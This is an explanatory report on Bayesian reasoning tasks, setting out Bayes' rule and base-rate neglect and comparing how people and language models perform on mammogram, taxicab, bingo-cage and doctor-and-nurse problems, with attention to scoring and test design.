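# Bayesian Inference in Language Models and Humans: Accuracy, Rigidity and Test Design

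## What is a Bayesian inference task, and what would it mean to solve one by a fixed rule?

Bayesian inference means using a formula called Bayes' rule to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. A doctor faces this kind of problem when estimating the chance that a patient who tested positive is ill. So does a juror who hears that a defendant's DNA matches a sample. Psychologists have given people such problems since at least the 1960s, mostly to see how far untrained judgment departs from the formula. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn how accurate the answers are and how the models reach them.

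Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave a small problem about a doctor and a nurse to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models. The models did about as well as people, but Vitali and Banaji judged their reasoning "more rule-based and rigid". This criticism seems odd at first, because Bayes' formula is itself a rule, and a respondent who follows it exactly is supposed to get full marks. To assess the criticism, we need to know which rule the models were faulted for following.

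### Bayes' rule in two forms

Take a hypothesis, say that a woman has breast cancer, and a piece of evidence, say a positive mammogram. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the evidence. It often comes from a base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, and here there are two: the probability of a positive mammogram if the woman has cancer, and the probability of one if she does not. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true, Bayes' rule is:

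P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

The part before the division sign is the chance that the hypothesis is true and the evidence turns up. The part in brackets is the chance that the evidence turns up, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The formula follows in a couple of lines from the definition of conditional probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls it "a mathematical triviality". It is useful because likelihoods are often easier to measure than posteriors. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a test is positive in patients who have the disease.

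Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, describe giving practising physicians a mammogram problem. Of women aged 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive in 80% of women who have cancer (its sensitivity) and in 10% of women who do not (its false-positive rate). The task is to find the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The probability that she does not have cancer and tests positive is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099. These sum to 0.107, so the posterior is 0.008 ÷ 0.107, or about 7.5%.

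The same problem is much easier to follow in counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who do not have cancer, 99 test positive. That makes 107 positive tests, and 8 of the 107 women have cancer. The mathematics is the same, but there is no separate step of multiplying by the base rate, because the counts already reflect it. There are few true positives because few of the women have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage stress that the counts must come from a sample that preserves the base rate. If someone instead tests 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without, 800 and 100 test positive, and these counts no longer reflect the base rate. Dividing 800 by 900 gives 89%, which is correct only for a population in which half the women have cancer.

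The other standard form of the rule uses odds, meaning a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. In this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under its rival. For the mammogram it is 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 8 gives 8 to 99, which is 8 chances in 107, as before. The odds form separates the strength of the evidence from the starting odds, which are easy to confuse. A positive mammogram is fairly strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, but cancer is still unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

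Gigerenzer and Hoffrage report a case from real counselling sessions in which an AIDS counsellor ignored the base rate. The counsellor told a low-risk client that about 0.1% of men like him had HIV, and that the test was right 99.9% of the time for both infected and uninfected men. When asked what a positive result would mean, the counsellor said the chance of infection would be 99.9%. The correct posterior probability was 50%, because the prior odds were 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio was 999. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate too little weight relative to the new evidence. A different error, conservatism, is changing one's belief less than the evidence warrants.

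### Three kinds of task

Experiments in this field differ mainly in who supplies the numbers. In a word problem such as the mammogram question, the experimenter states all of them. There is one correct posterior, the Bayesian reference. The respondent has to match each number to its term in Bayes' rule and then do the arithmetic. The best-known word problems have been in print for decades with their answers, which is a drawback for testing language models because a model may have seen them in training.

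In a second kind of task the respondent sees draws from one of two urns or cages and has to judge which it was. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, took over a design of this sort from experiments that the economists El-Gamal and Grether ran with students in the 1990s. Two bingo cages hold balls with two kinds of marking. Two thirds of the balls in cage A carry the letter N, and half of those in cage B do. The experimenter throws a die to pick a cage out of sight, for instance cage A on a 1 or a 2, which fixes the prior for A at one third. Then comes a sample of six balls, each returned to the cage before the next draw, and the respondent names the more likely cage. Bayes' rule gives these posteriors for cage A:

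| N balls among the six | Prior for A: 1/3 | Prior for A: 1/2 | Prior for A: 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 3 | 26% | 41% | 58% |
| 4 | 41% | 58% | 74% |
| 5 | 58% | 74% | 85% |

Four N balls favour cage A, but not by enough to outweigh its prior of one third, so B is still the better choice. Mu and colleagues prove that choosing the cage with the higher posterior maximises the chance of being right, so in this task the Bayesian choice is also the best possible choice. The setting is deliberately bare because, as Grether objected in a passage Mu and colleagues quote, the verbal descriptions of people and situations in more lifelike problems carry information that the experimenter cannot control.

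The third kind of task omits that control by design. In the doctor and nurse problem, which Vitali and Banaji adapted from earlier work with human participants, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The respondent estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then learns that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery, and estimates the chance again. Either before or after these estimates, the respondent also estimates the percentages of doctors and nurses of that sex who perform surgery. If a respondent starts with a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, thinks that 40% of male doctors and 2% of male nurses perform surgery, and learns that the man performed surgery, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds rise from 7 to 3 to 140 to 3, so the reference is about 98%.

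That 98% is calculated entirely from the respondent's own estimates. Someone with absurd beliefs about hospitals can score perfectly if their final estimate is consistent with their earlier ones, whereas nobody can score perfectly on the mammogram problem with the wrong base rate. Results from tasks that measure whether a respondent's answers are consistent with each other are therefore not interchangeable with results from tasks that measure whether an answer is correct.

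Respondents may not use the base rate they are given. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, point out that most studies assume people's priors match the stated figure without measuring them. A participant who distrusts that figure and updates correctly from their own will look biased. Howe and colleagues asked people to draw their beliefs about a bag of red and blue chips as a histogram, before and after seeing some chips. The correct update depends on the shape of the prior as well as its average. Two people may both expect a third of the chips to be red, but one believes the bag is a fairly even mixture with somewhat more blue, while the other believes it is nearly all one colour, probably blue. After seeing a single red chip, the first should expect about 43% red and the second more than 70%.

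### A language model as a respondent

A language model is a large neural network, a web of simple connected computing units. Developers set the strengths of the connections, called weights, by training the network. The main phase of training adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics. To produce text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most probable option, and at higher values the same question can produce different answers.

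Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the terms "reasoning systems" and "chains of thought" for much the same things, and illustrates them with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning mode answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settled on the coffee bean.

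A reasoning mode gives a model room to work through a Bayesian problem in writing. A model that must answer the mammogram question with a bare number has to produce 7.5% without any written steps. With a reasoning mode, the model can write down the two products, add them, divide, and check the result. A model without such a mode can also work step by step if the prompt encourages it, but not all prompts do. Vitali and Banaji told their models to reply exactly in a template with slots for numbers, which left no space for written calculation. Even when a model does produce a trace, we cannot assume that it faithfully records the computation behind the answer.

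Sampling also differs between experiments on models and experiments on humans. Vitali and Banaji ran 420 separate sessions with each model and compared them with the answers of 294 people. The people had different educations, jobs and experiences of hospitals, while each model's 420 sessions all came from one set of weights. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from a model's range of possible answers, but are not independent in the way that different people are. An analyst who treats 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants will get confidence intervals that are far too narrow. More sessions give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt, but no information about other models. Lin argued in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025)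 that when a study has fewer than five models, the comparison between them is essentially descriptive.

The opposite mistake is to ask a model once and take its answer as typical. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes this as a version of an old error in experimental psychology, treating a random sample as a fixed quantity. An apparent effect of changing the prompt may then be only random variation between answers.

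Vitali and Banaji call the models rigid partly because the models' answers hardly varied while the human answers were spread out. But the human answers came from different people. If one surgeon could answer the same question 420 times with no memory of the earlier occasions, the answers would probably cluster tightly too, and nobody would call the surgeon rigid for that. A lack of variation between sessions is weak evidence about how a model reasons, and the answers themselves are better evidence.

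### Three things that "fixed rule" can mean

Solving a Bayesian inference task by a fixed rule could mean that the respondent applies Bayes' formula every time. The procedure is fixed, but its inputs come from the problem, so its output changes with the base rate and the likelihoods. The answer is correct if the inputs are correct and the problem has the structure the formula assumes, so following a fixed rule in this sense is not in itself a flaw.

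Another meaning concerns the inputs, specifically all-or-nothing likelihoods, which are stated as exactly 0% or 100%. Vitali and Banaji mainly had this meaning in mind. In 99 to 100% of trials on the doctor and nurse problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and otherwise at default settings, put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Dividing by zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the posterior is 100% for any prior above zero. Suppose someone gives the man only a 10% chance of being the doctor and thinks that 50% of doctors perform surgery. If 1% of nurses do as well, the posterior is about 85%. If no nurses do, it is 100%, as it would be with a prior of 90% or 0.1%. Later evidence can't lower it, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with probability 1 keeps that probability.

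In this case a respondent can apply the formula correctly and still go wrong by turning "nurses hardly ever do this" into "nurses never do this". Zero is sometimes correct, as when a cage contains no red balls and so cannot yield one. The models' zero is also partly defensible, because "performing surgery" could reasonably mean the surgeon's part of the operation, and a respondent who thinks in whole percentages may write 0 for anything below half a percent. These reasons make zero an understandable answer to a survey question, but it is still not a safe number to use in a division.

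The last meaning is repeating the answer to a recognised puzzle. A model whose training text contains the mammogram problem may produce "about 7.5%" because those words tend to follow that question. Lin counts such contamination of test items among the main threats to research on models. Recall is hard to spot because the recalled answer is correct for the original problem. It is also correct for a reworded problem, which has new wording but the same mathematical structure. If the story is about faulty parts in a factory, with the same percentages in the same roles, the answer is still 7.5%. An altered problem looks like the known one but has a different structure and a different answer. For example, the original story might stay the same except that "10% of women without cancer test positive" becomes "10% of women who test positive do not have cancer". The answer is then 90%, with no calculation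 needed, and a respondent who still says 7.5% has recognised the puzzle without reading the question.

### What flexible reasoning would look like

These distinctions allow a definition of flexibility that does not require guessing what happens inside a model. A respondent is flexible if its answers change to the new correct value when the structure of the problem changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Both conditions are necessary, because someone who answers 50% to every problem would pass a test of stability under rewording, and someone who guesses at random would pass a test that only checked whether answers change.

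Lin gives an example from a related field. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, outscored both people and GPT-4 on a test of recognising social blunders, where the right answer was usually that the speaker had not known some awkward fact. When researchers added stories implying that the speaker did know, the model still attributed ignorance. Its high score had come from a bias towards that answer, which happened to suit the test. The same check can be applied to any model, and to Bayesian problems as well as social ones.

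The standard can be hard to apply because it is not always obvious which changes affect only the wording. Percentages and counts describe the same mammogram problem, yet far more of the physicians in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's study reached the right answer from counts. Under a strict reading of the definition, those physicians were not flexible reasoners, so a model that makes errors when the format changes is not necessarily less flexible than people are. In tasks where respondents supply the numbers, changing "doctor and nurse" to "pilot and flight attendant" may also legitimately change the prior.

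A model could also satisfy the definition by following a fixed rule. One that applied Bayes' formula mechanically to every problem, with the right inputs each time, would satisfy it. A model with a narrower rule might also do so for a long time. In the cage experiment above, a respondent could ignore probability and memorise three thresholds: choose A if there are more than four N balls when the prior is one third, more than three when it is one half, and more than two when it is two thirds. Those choices agree with Bayes' rule in every row of the table. Another round of the same series used seven draws, with 40% N balls in cage A and 60% in cage B. In that round an N ball is evidence for B, so with even priors the memorised threshold picks the wrong cage for every possible sample.

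## How well do people do on these tasks?

When a word problem states its numbers as percentages, about 4% of people find the right answer. In most of the cage experiments, students' choices were 93% to 96% as good as those of an ideal Bayesian. Both kinds of task use Bayes' rule, so a claim that a language model has reached "human level" means little unless we know the task, the people and the scoring method.

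### Word problems in percentages

The low figures come from a line of research that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, quote the pair's verdict that man is "not a conservative Bayesian: he is not Bayesian at all". In one of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known experiments, participants read a short description of a man and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants believed that the description came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. If both groups read the description the same way, the first group's odds that he was an engineer should have been more than five times the second's, but the two groups gave similar answers. Kahneman and Tversky explained that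 people judge by representativeness, meaning how closely the man resembles their idea of an engineer, which does not depend on how many engineers are in the pool.

Their taxicab problem has the same structure, with all the numbers filled in. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was blue and the witness says so is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The chance that it was green and the witness says "blue" is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The posterior probability that the cab was blue is therefore 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.17), or 41%. People usually answer 80%, which is the witness's reliability.

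Experts can also do badly in their own field. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave a diagnosis problem to 60 people at four Harvard Medical School teaching hospitals: 20 fourth-year students, 20 interns and 20 attending physicians. Mike and Hazzan (2022) reproduce the question in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, and participants had to estimate the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Only 18% gave the correct answer, which is about 2%. The question omits the test's sensitivity, so respondents have to assume that it is 100%. This flaw does not excuse high answers, because a less sensitive test would make the correct figure even lower.

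Later work with clinicians produced similar results. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023), clinicians who receive the numbers as conditional probabilities answer correctly in about 10% of cases and often mistake the test's sensitivity for the answer.

### The same problems in counts

Much of this difficulty depends on how the problem presents its numbers. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued that one must specify the format of the information before asking whether the mind has a procedure for Bayesian inference. Their participants solved 22% of problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 48% when they were given as counts, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), a literature review. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that counts also helped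 physicians on all four diagnostic tasks in their study, and that 46% of the physicians' answers were correct in that format.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby also rewrote the Harvard problem using counts. In their version, which Mike and Hazzan reproduce, one in every 1,000 Americans has the disease, everyone who has it tests positive, and so do 50 of every 1,000 healthy people. A lottery picks 1,000 Americans, and participants fill in how many of those who test positive have the disease, as "__ out of __". On this version 56% were right, compared with 18% on the original. The counts may not explain the whole rise, because the new version also stated the sensitivity, explained what a false positive is and made clear that the sample was random, and the participants were different people.

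Mike and Hazzan ran a closer comparison with people taking introductory machine-learning courses. They turned the Harvard problem into a question about software that detects lions in photographs, keeping the same percentages and offering seven answers. Of 98 respondents, 39% chose the correct answer and 32% chose 95%. Another 153 people answered both the lion question and a matching question about diseased tomato plants that used counts instead of percentages. Of these, 50% answered the lion question correctly and 58% answered the tomato question correctly, a much smaller gap. Many respondents probably knew some probability theory, since more than half of those in the first group who answered correctly cited Bayes' rule.

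People do much better with counts than with probabilities, but most still get the answer wrong. The best source for overall figures is a meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs. An early version, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covered 90 effects from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the averages from the published version as 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with counts. Adding a diagram or other visual aid raises these to 26% and 47%, according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026).

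Weber and colleagues found that in those cases, many participants converted the counts they had been given back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. Numeracy also matters. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those already good with numbers.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people evolved to learn from counts of events they experienced, and that counts require fewer calculation steps. On the rival "nested sets" account, counts have no special status, and any format helps if it shows which group is part of which. Fenwick and colleagues describe a training study by Sirota and colleagues that favours the rival account. Students who trained on problems worded as chances improved about as much as students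 who trained on counts, with 64% to 74% correct afterwards, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between the two groups.

If the rival account is right, the 4% figure is a better measure of how hard it is to see the structure of a paragraph of percentages than of how people weigh evidence. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) suggest that the standard problems may themselves cause base-rate neglect by overwhelming people with statistical concepts. They prefer to describe base rates in words such as "rarely" and "very often".

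### Choosing between cages

People look much better when they watch balls come out of a cage and only have to say which cage the balls more likely came from. Mu and colleagues reanalysed El-Gamal and Grether's cage experiments and similar ones by Charles Holt and Angela Smith. They scored participants by decision efficiency, a person's expected rate of correct choices divided by an ideal Bayesian's.

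| Experiment | Participants | Decision efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| El-Gamal and Grether, California, six draws | 221 students | 93% |
| El-Gamal and Grether, Wisconsin, six draws | 79 students | 96.5% |
| El-Gamal and Grether, Wisconsin, seven draws | the same 79 | 95.5% |
| Holt and Smith, laboratory | 22 | 96% |
| Holt and Smith, online | 24 or 30 (Mu and colleagues give both) | 91% |

Mu and colleagues write in their introduction that human efficiency is "above 96%". That is true of the Wisconsin students on six draws, but it is too high as a summary of the table.

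These percentages are also less impressive than they sound, because chance plays a large part in the game. In the California version, even an ideal Bayesian picks the right cage only 70% of the time. Tossing a coin gives the right answer 50% of the time, an efficiency of 71%. If the three priors come up equally often, a respondent who ignores the prior completely and picks cage A whenever at least four of the six balls carry an N is right about 67% of the time, an efficiency of about 96%. That respondent would do better than the average California student. High efficiency in this game therefore shows that people make few mistakes that greatly reduce their chance of being right, but it is very weak evidence that they use the base rate.

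A stricter measure is the share of choices that match the Bayesian choice. This share was 81% in California and 82% in Wisconsin. Efficiency is higher because most of the Wisconsin students' mistakes came when the posterior was close to 50%, where a wrong choice lowers efficiency only slightly.

Individual results also vary widely around the averages. Students in Wisconsin made the Bayesian choice between 54% and 100% of the time. Mu and colleagues used a statistical model to sort these students into three types. About a third balanced the prior and the sample properly and chose almost optimally. Roughly a quarter relied too heavily on the prior, and the remaining 44% relied too heavily on the sample, as Kahneman and Tversky would have predicted.

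The Wisconsin experiment includes one good test of flexibility: it changes the number of draws from six to seven, so a threshold memorised for six draws no longer works. The students played the two versions on successive days, half of them in each order. Their efficiency was only one percentage point lower with seven draws than with six, so few of them can have relied on a memorised threshold.

Holt and Smith asked for a probability instead of a choice, which is more revealing. Mu and colleagues classed 45% of the laboratory participants as roughly Bayesian but error-prone. The other 55% gave probabilities too close to 50%. This reduced their efficiency only slightly, because Mu and colleagues counted each report as a choice of the cage it favoured, so a report of 60% when the answer was 80% scored as fully correct.

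### Conservatism, and how it coexists with base-rate neglect

In the first wave of research, in the 1960s, Ward Edwards and others gave people bags of poker chips. Their main finding was that people's answers stayed too close to 50%, an error called conservatism. Suppose one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, another is 30% red and 70% blue, and a coin toss decides which one you get. You draw twelve chips, putting each one back, and see eight red and four blue. The likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the chance that you have the mostly red bag is 97%. Edwards reported that people typically answered between 70% and 80%.

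Conservatism seems to contradict base-rate neglect. The poker-chip participants made too little of the new evidence, whereas the Harvard physicians apparently thought of nothing else. But the two errors concern different terms of Bayes' rule, and the same person can make both. We can write a person's answer as

posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

where a perfect Bayesian has both a and b equal to 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and conservatism means that b is below 1. Mu and colleagues' model of beliefs is a version of this formula, with terms for bias and random error added.

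Someone for whom a and b are both one half would look conservative on the poker chip problem, answering 84% instead of 97%. The prior odds there are even, so a makes no difference. On the Harvard problem, where the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 20, the same person would answer 12% instead of 2% and appear to neglect the base rate. The same values of a and b produce both errors because the prior is even in the first problem and far from even in the second.

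You therefore can't tell from a single answer which error someone has made. For this reason, Howe and colleagues had people draw their beliefs both before and after seeing some chips. In the main condition of their first experiment, 107 people saw four red chips and one blue one. Most of them ignored their own stated prior completely or almost completely. They also updated somewhat less than the evidence warranted. Across individuals, there was no clear relationship between neglecting base rates and being conservative.

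These participants had no information about the mix of chips, so it may have been sensible for them to drop a prior they had just made up. In two further experiments, Howe and colleagues gave people an explicit prior. People neglected this prior less, though most of those in the second experiment still showed both errors to some degree.

### The doctor and the nurse

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) ran the original doctor and nurse experiment, in which people supply every number themselves, and reported it in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*. They recruited 899 people online, paid them 50 cents each and set no time limit. Later studies of models use the comparison from the 294 participants who learned that either the man or the woman had performed surgery.

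Before hearing about the surgery, participants gave the man a 69% chance of being the doctor on average, or the woman a 30% chance, depending on which of the two they would learn about. Afterwards their average answers were close to what Bayes' rule implies from their own estimates:

| Who performed surgery | Average answer | Bayesian reference |
|---|---|---|
| The man | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| The woman | 78.0% | 72.2% |

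Cao and colleagues conclude that people integrate priors and likelihoods "as a Bayesian statistician would". That is a fair description of the averages, and they report a close match for individuals as well. But participants also made the familiar error of giving their own base rates less influence than Bayes' rule requires. By their own estimates, a man who performed surgery should have been 15.5 points more likely to be the doctor than a woman who did, but the gap in their answers was 8.4 points. In a second scenario, about a pilot, the gap should have been 31 points and was 22. This may be because participants did not want to treat the sexes differently.

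Up to 41% of participants in each group also gave all-or-nothing likelihoods that made surgery conclusive proof of being a doctor, typically by saying that no nurses perform it. Vitali and Banaji reanalysed these data and found that people's final answers depended moderately on whether they had estimated the likelihoods first or last.

A different question produced a very different result. Cao and colleagues told another 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and asked who was more likely to be a doctor. 93% said that the two were equally likely, and on average they rated someone who favoured the man as unfair and unintelligent. A further 348 people took both kinds of test in one sitting. They gave near-Bayesian percentages for the pilot, and then 79% of them said that the male and female surgeons were equally likely to be doctors. Depending on the question used, a researcher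 could truthfully report from this study that people are excellent Bayesians or that hardly any of them are.

### Choosing a human benchmark

A model should be compared with people who did the same task, in the same format, under the same scoring. This is fairly easy for the cage and hospital tasks. A model that chooses between cages should be compared with El-Gamal and Grether's students on the same draws, preferably on the share of Bayesian choices as well as efficiency. Payment is not much of a concern here, because in California the efficiency of students who could win a $10 bonus (93.5%) did not differ significantly from that of students who could not (92.3%). A model that supplies its own estimates about doctors and nurses should be compared with Cao and colleagues' 294 participants.

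Comparing models with people fairly is harder on word problems, because the 4% figure comes mostly from people with no special training and no aids. It is a reasonable benchmark for a model that must answer immediately with only a number, although even that model's training text probably included Bayes' rule many times. For a model with a reasoning mode, the fair comparison is a person who has learned the method and has time and paper.

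Fenwick and colleagues review studies of people trained in Bayesian inference. In a study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, participants got almost nothing right before training. They got about 60% right after training in the formula, and 75% to 90% after training in how to turn probabilities into counts. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to about 20%. When the researchers offered a reward, however, people trained in the formula kept their score at about 70%, and some said in interviews that they had practised in the meantime. A reward evidently matters more when effort can make up for what people have forgotten. In a study of South Korean medical students by Kim and colleagues, about 86% of answers were correct soon after either kind of training. A language model's weights do not change between sessions, so its scores are better compared with those of people tested soon after training.

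A figure for experts would also be useful. Fenwick and colleagues say that mathematically trained people can be highly accurate even with probabilities, but they cite a manuscript still in preparation.

People and models should also have comparable aids. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports that people gave better answers when they could move cards around, whether the problems used counts or probabilities. If only the exact posterior is accepted, arithmetic errors also lower scores. Someone who correctly reduces the mammogram problem to 0.008 ÷ 0.107 but divides incorrectly gets no credit, while a model that can run code will not make that mistake. Either people should have a calculator, or the scorer should mark the set-up separately from the calculation.

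The choice also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital deciding whether a model should help interpret test results needs to know how well its own clinicians do with the tools they normally use, so the 10% and 46% figures for physicians are more relevant than anything from a training study. A researcher asking whether a model can reason about probability should compare it with the most capable people. A model would need 82% agreement with Bayes' rule to beat the average Wisconsin student and 100% to match the best.

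## How accurate are models when the problem states all the information?

By 2026, the leading language models made almost no mistakes on small problems that state every number, if they could calculate before answering. In 2023, a chatbot could solve the mammogram problem in March and fail it in August.

### Chatbots in 2023

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave chatbots the mammogram problem as counts, the format that people find easier. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 in 103, or 7.8%. In March 2023 ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote out Bayes' theorem and arrived at 7.7%. Google's Bard answered 10%, explaining that 10% of women aged 40 have breast cancer. Bard had misread the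 base rate, which is 1%, and given it as the answer. This is the opposite of base-rate neglect, because the answer doesn't take the test result into account.

By August the two models' results had reversed. Bard gave 7.83%, while GPT-3.5 guessed "around 40-50%" without calculating. The newer GPT-4 got 7.77% by counting. Talboy and Fuller asked each chatbot only once on each date, so we can't tell whether the models had changed or their answers varied between sessions. The prompt also told the models to imagine being a human without reference materials and that guesses were acceptable, which may have encouraged GPT-3.5 to guess.

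Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem, writing only that "very few" women have breast cancer and that "some" of those without it test positive. When asked to guess a figure, GPT-3.5 in March still answered about 7.7%. That number can't be derived from the question, so it almost certainly came from published versions of the problem.

For *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, Weisenthal (2024) asked GPT-3.5 in mid-2023 for formulas instead of numbers. Asked for the probability of A given B and C, the model wrote a valid form of Bayes' rule all 20 times. When A, B and C were replaced with Covid, a positive test and a cough, half of the 20 answers used the test's overall sensitivity instead of its sensitivity in people with a cough. Mentioning "sensitivity" and "specificity" in the request raised this share to 80%. Weisenthal counts these answers as errors because one study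 found a rapid Covid test more sensitive in people with symptoms (93%) than in people without (79%). But medical teaching commonly treats a test's sensitivity as fixed, so the model may have been repeating a textbook simplification.

### Calculation and resemblance in the same models

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested fifteen models in the summer of 2024, asking each question many times. One question was the taxicab problem with a new story, in which a witness judges an attacker's height instead of a cab's colour. It kept the original percentages, so the answer was still 41%. The five strongest models in the study (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) were right 96% of the time, while smaller or older models were right 11% of the time. In earlier studies, fewer than 35% of people had solved the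 problem. When the problem included an irrelevant figure about heights in the general population, the five strongest models' accuracy fell to 75%.

Another version had two witnesses who disagreed. One, who is right 80% of the time, said the attacker was tall, and the other, who is right 70% of the time, said the attacker was short. The prior odds of a tall attacker are 15 to 85. The first witness's statement multiplies them by 4 and the second's by 3/7, so the posterior probability of a tall attacker is 23%. Li and Rui, however, accepted only answers between 40% and 43%, which is the range for the first witness alone. Their reported 39% accuracy for the strongest models is therefore the share of answers that match a calculation without the second witness. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that share was 82%. The number of correct answers cannot be determined from their figures.

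Li and Rui's second experiment, a version of Kahneman and Tversky's engineers-and-lawyers problem, gave the base rate but not the likelihoods. In the scenario, psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors, of whom 75 were computer scientists in one version and 25 in the other. The model read a description of one professor, Jason, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. The prior odds are 3 in the first version and 1/3 in the second, so the posterior odds for the same description should differ by a factor of 9.

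When the description fitted neither field, GPT-4o correctly answered 75% and 25%, so the two odds differed by a factor of 9. When the description said that Jason enjoyed coding and mathematical puzzles, GPT-4o answered 78% and 74%, and the factor fell to 1.25. The factors for the other five models in this experiment, including Llama 3 70B, were also much closer to 1 than to 9. People did slightly better in earlier studies with base rates of 70% and 30%, where their factor was about 2 and should have been 5.4.

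Changing one word in the prompt fixed this. When told to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, GPT-4o worked through Bayes' rule and answered 95% and 67%, a difference of about a factor of 10 in the odds. So GPT-4o could use the base rate, but the original wording did not lead it to do the calculation.

In a third experiment, the models also had to supply the base rates, and prompting helped much less. GPT-4o gave a 62% chance that a graduate student described as loving plants and animals was studying agriculture or veterinary science. In separate sessions, it had estimated that only 4% of graduate students were in those fields, and that the description was about equally likely for students inside and outside them. Across five models, the probabilities they gave closely followed ratings of how much the student resembled a typical student of each field. Li and Rui suggest that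 training on human preferences teaches models to look for distinguishing features, while training on mathematics exercises teaches them to apply the formula, but they did not test this.

### Decision efficiency

The cage experiments leave no room for resemblance of this kind. To work out decision efficiency for them, Mu and colleagues start from the chance of being right after each sample. Let Π be the Bayesian posterior for cage A after a given sample, and let P be the probability that the respondent picks A. Then

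chance of being right = P × Π + (1 − P) × (1 − Π)

Efficiency is the average of this chance over all the samples, divided by the ideal Bayesian's average.

The simpler measure is accuracy, the share of choices that match the Bayesian choice. Suppose two people each see two samples of six balls, with a prior of one third for cage A. One sample has four N balls and the other has two, so the posteriors for A are 41% and 15%, and the Bayesian choice is B both times. The first person's only mistake is picking A on the four-N sample, and the second person's is picking A on the two-N sample, so both have an accuracy of 50%. The first person's chances of being right are 41% and 85%, compared with 59% and 85% for the Bayesian, which makes an efficiency of 126 ÷ 144, or 88%. The second person's chances are 59% and 15%, which makes an efficiency of 51%. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, while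 efficiency reflects that picking A was nearly a toss-up on the four-N sample and a bad mistake on the two-N sample.

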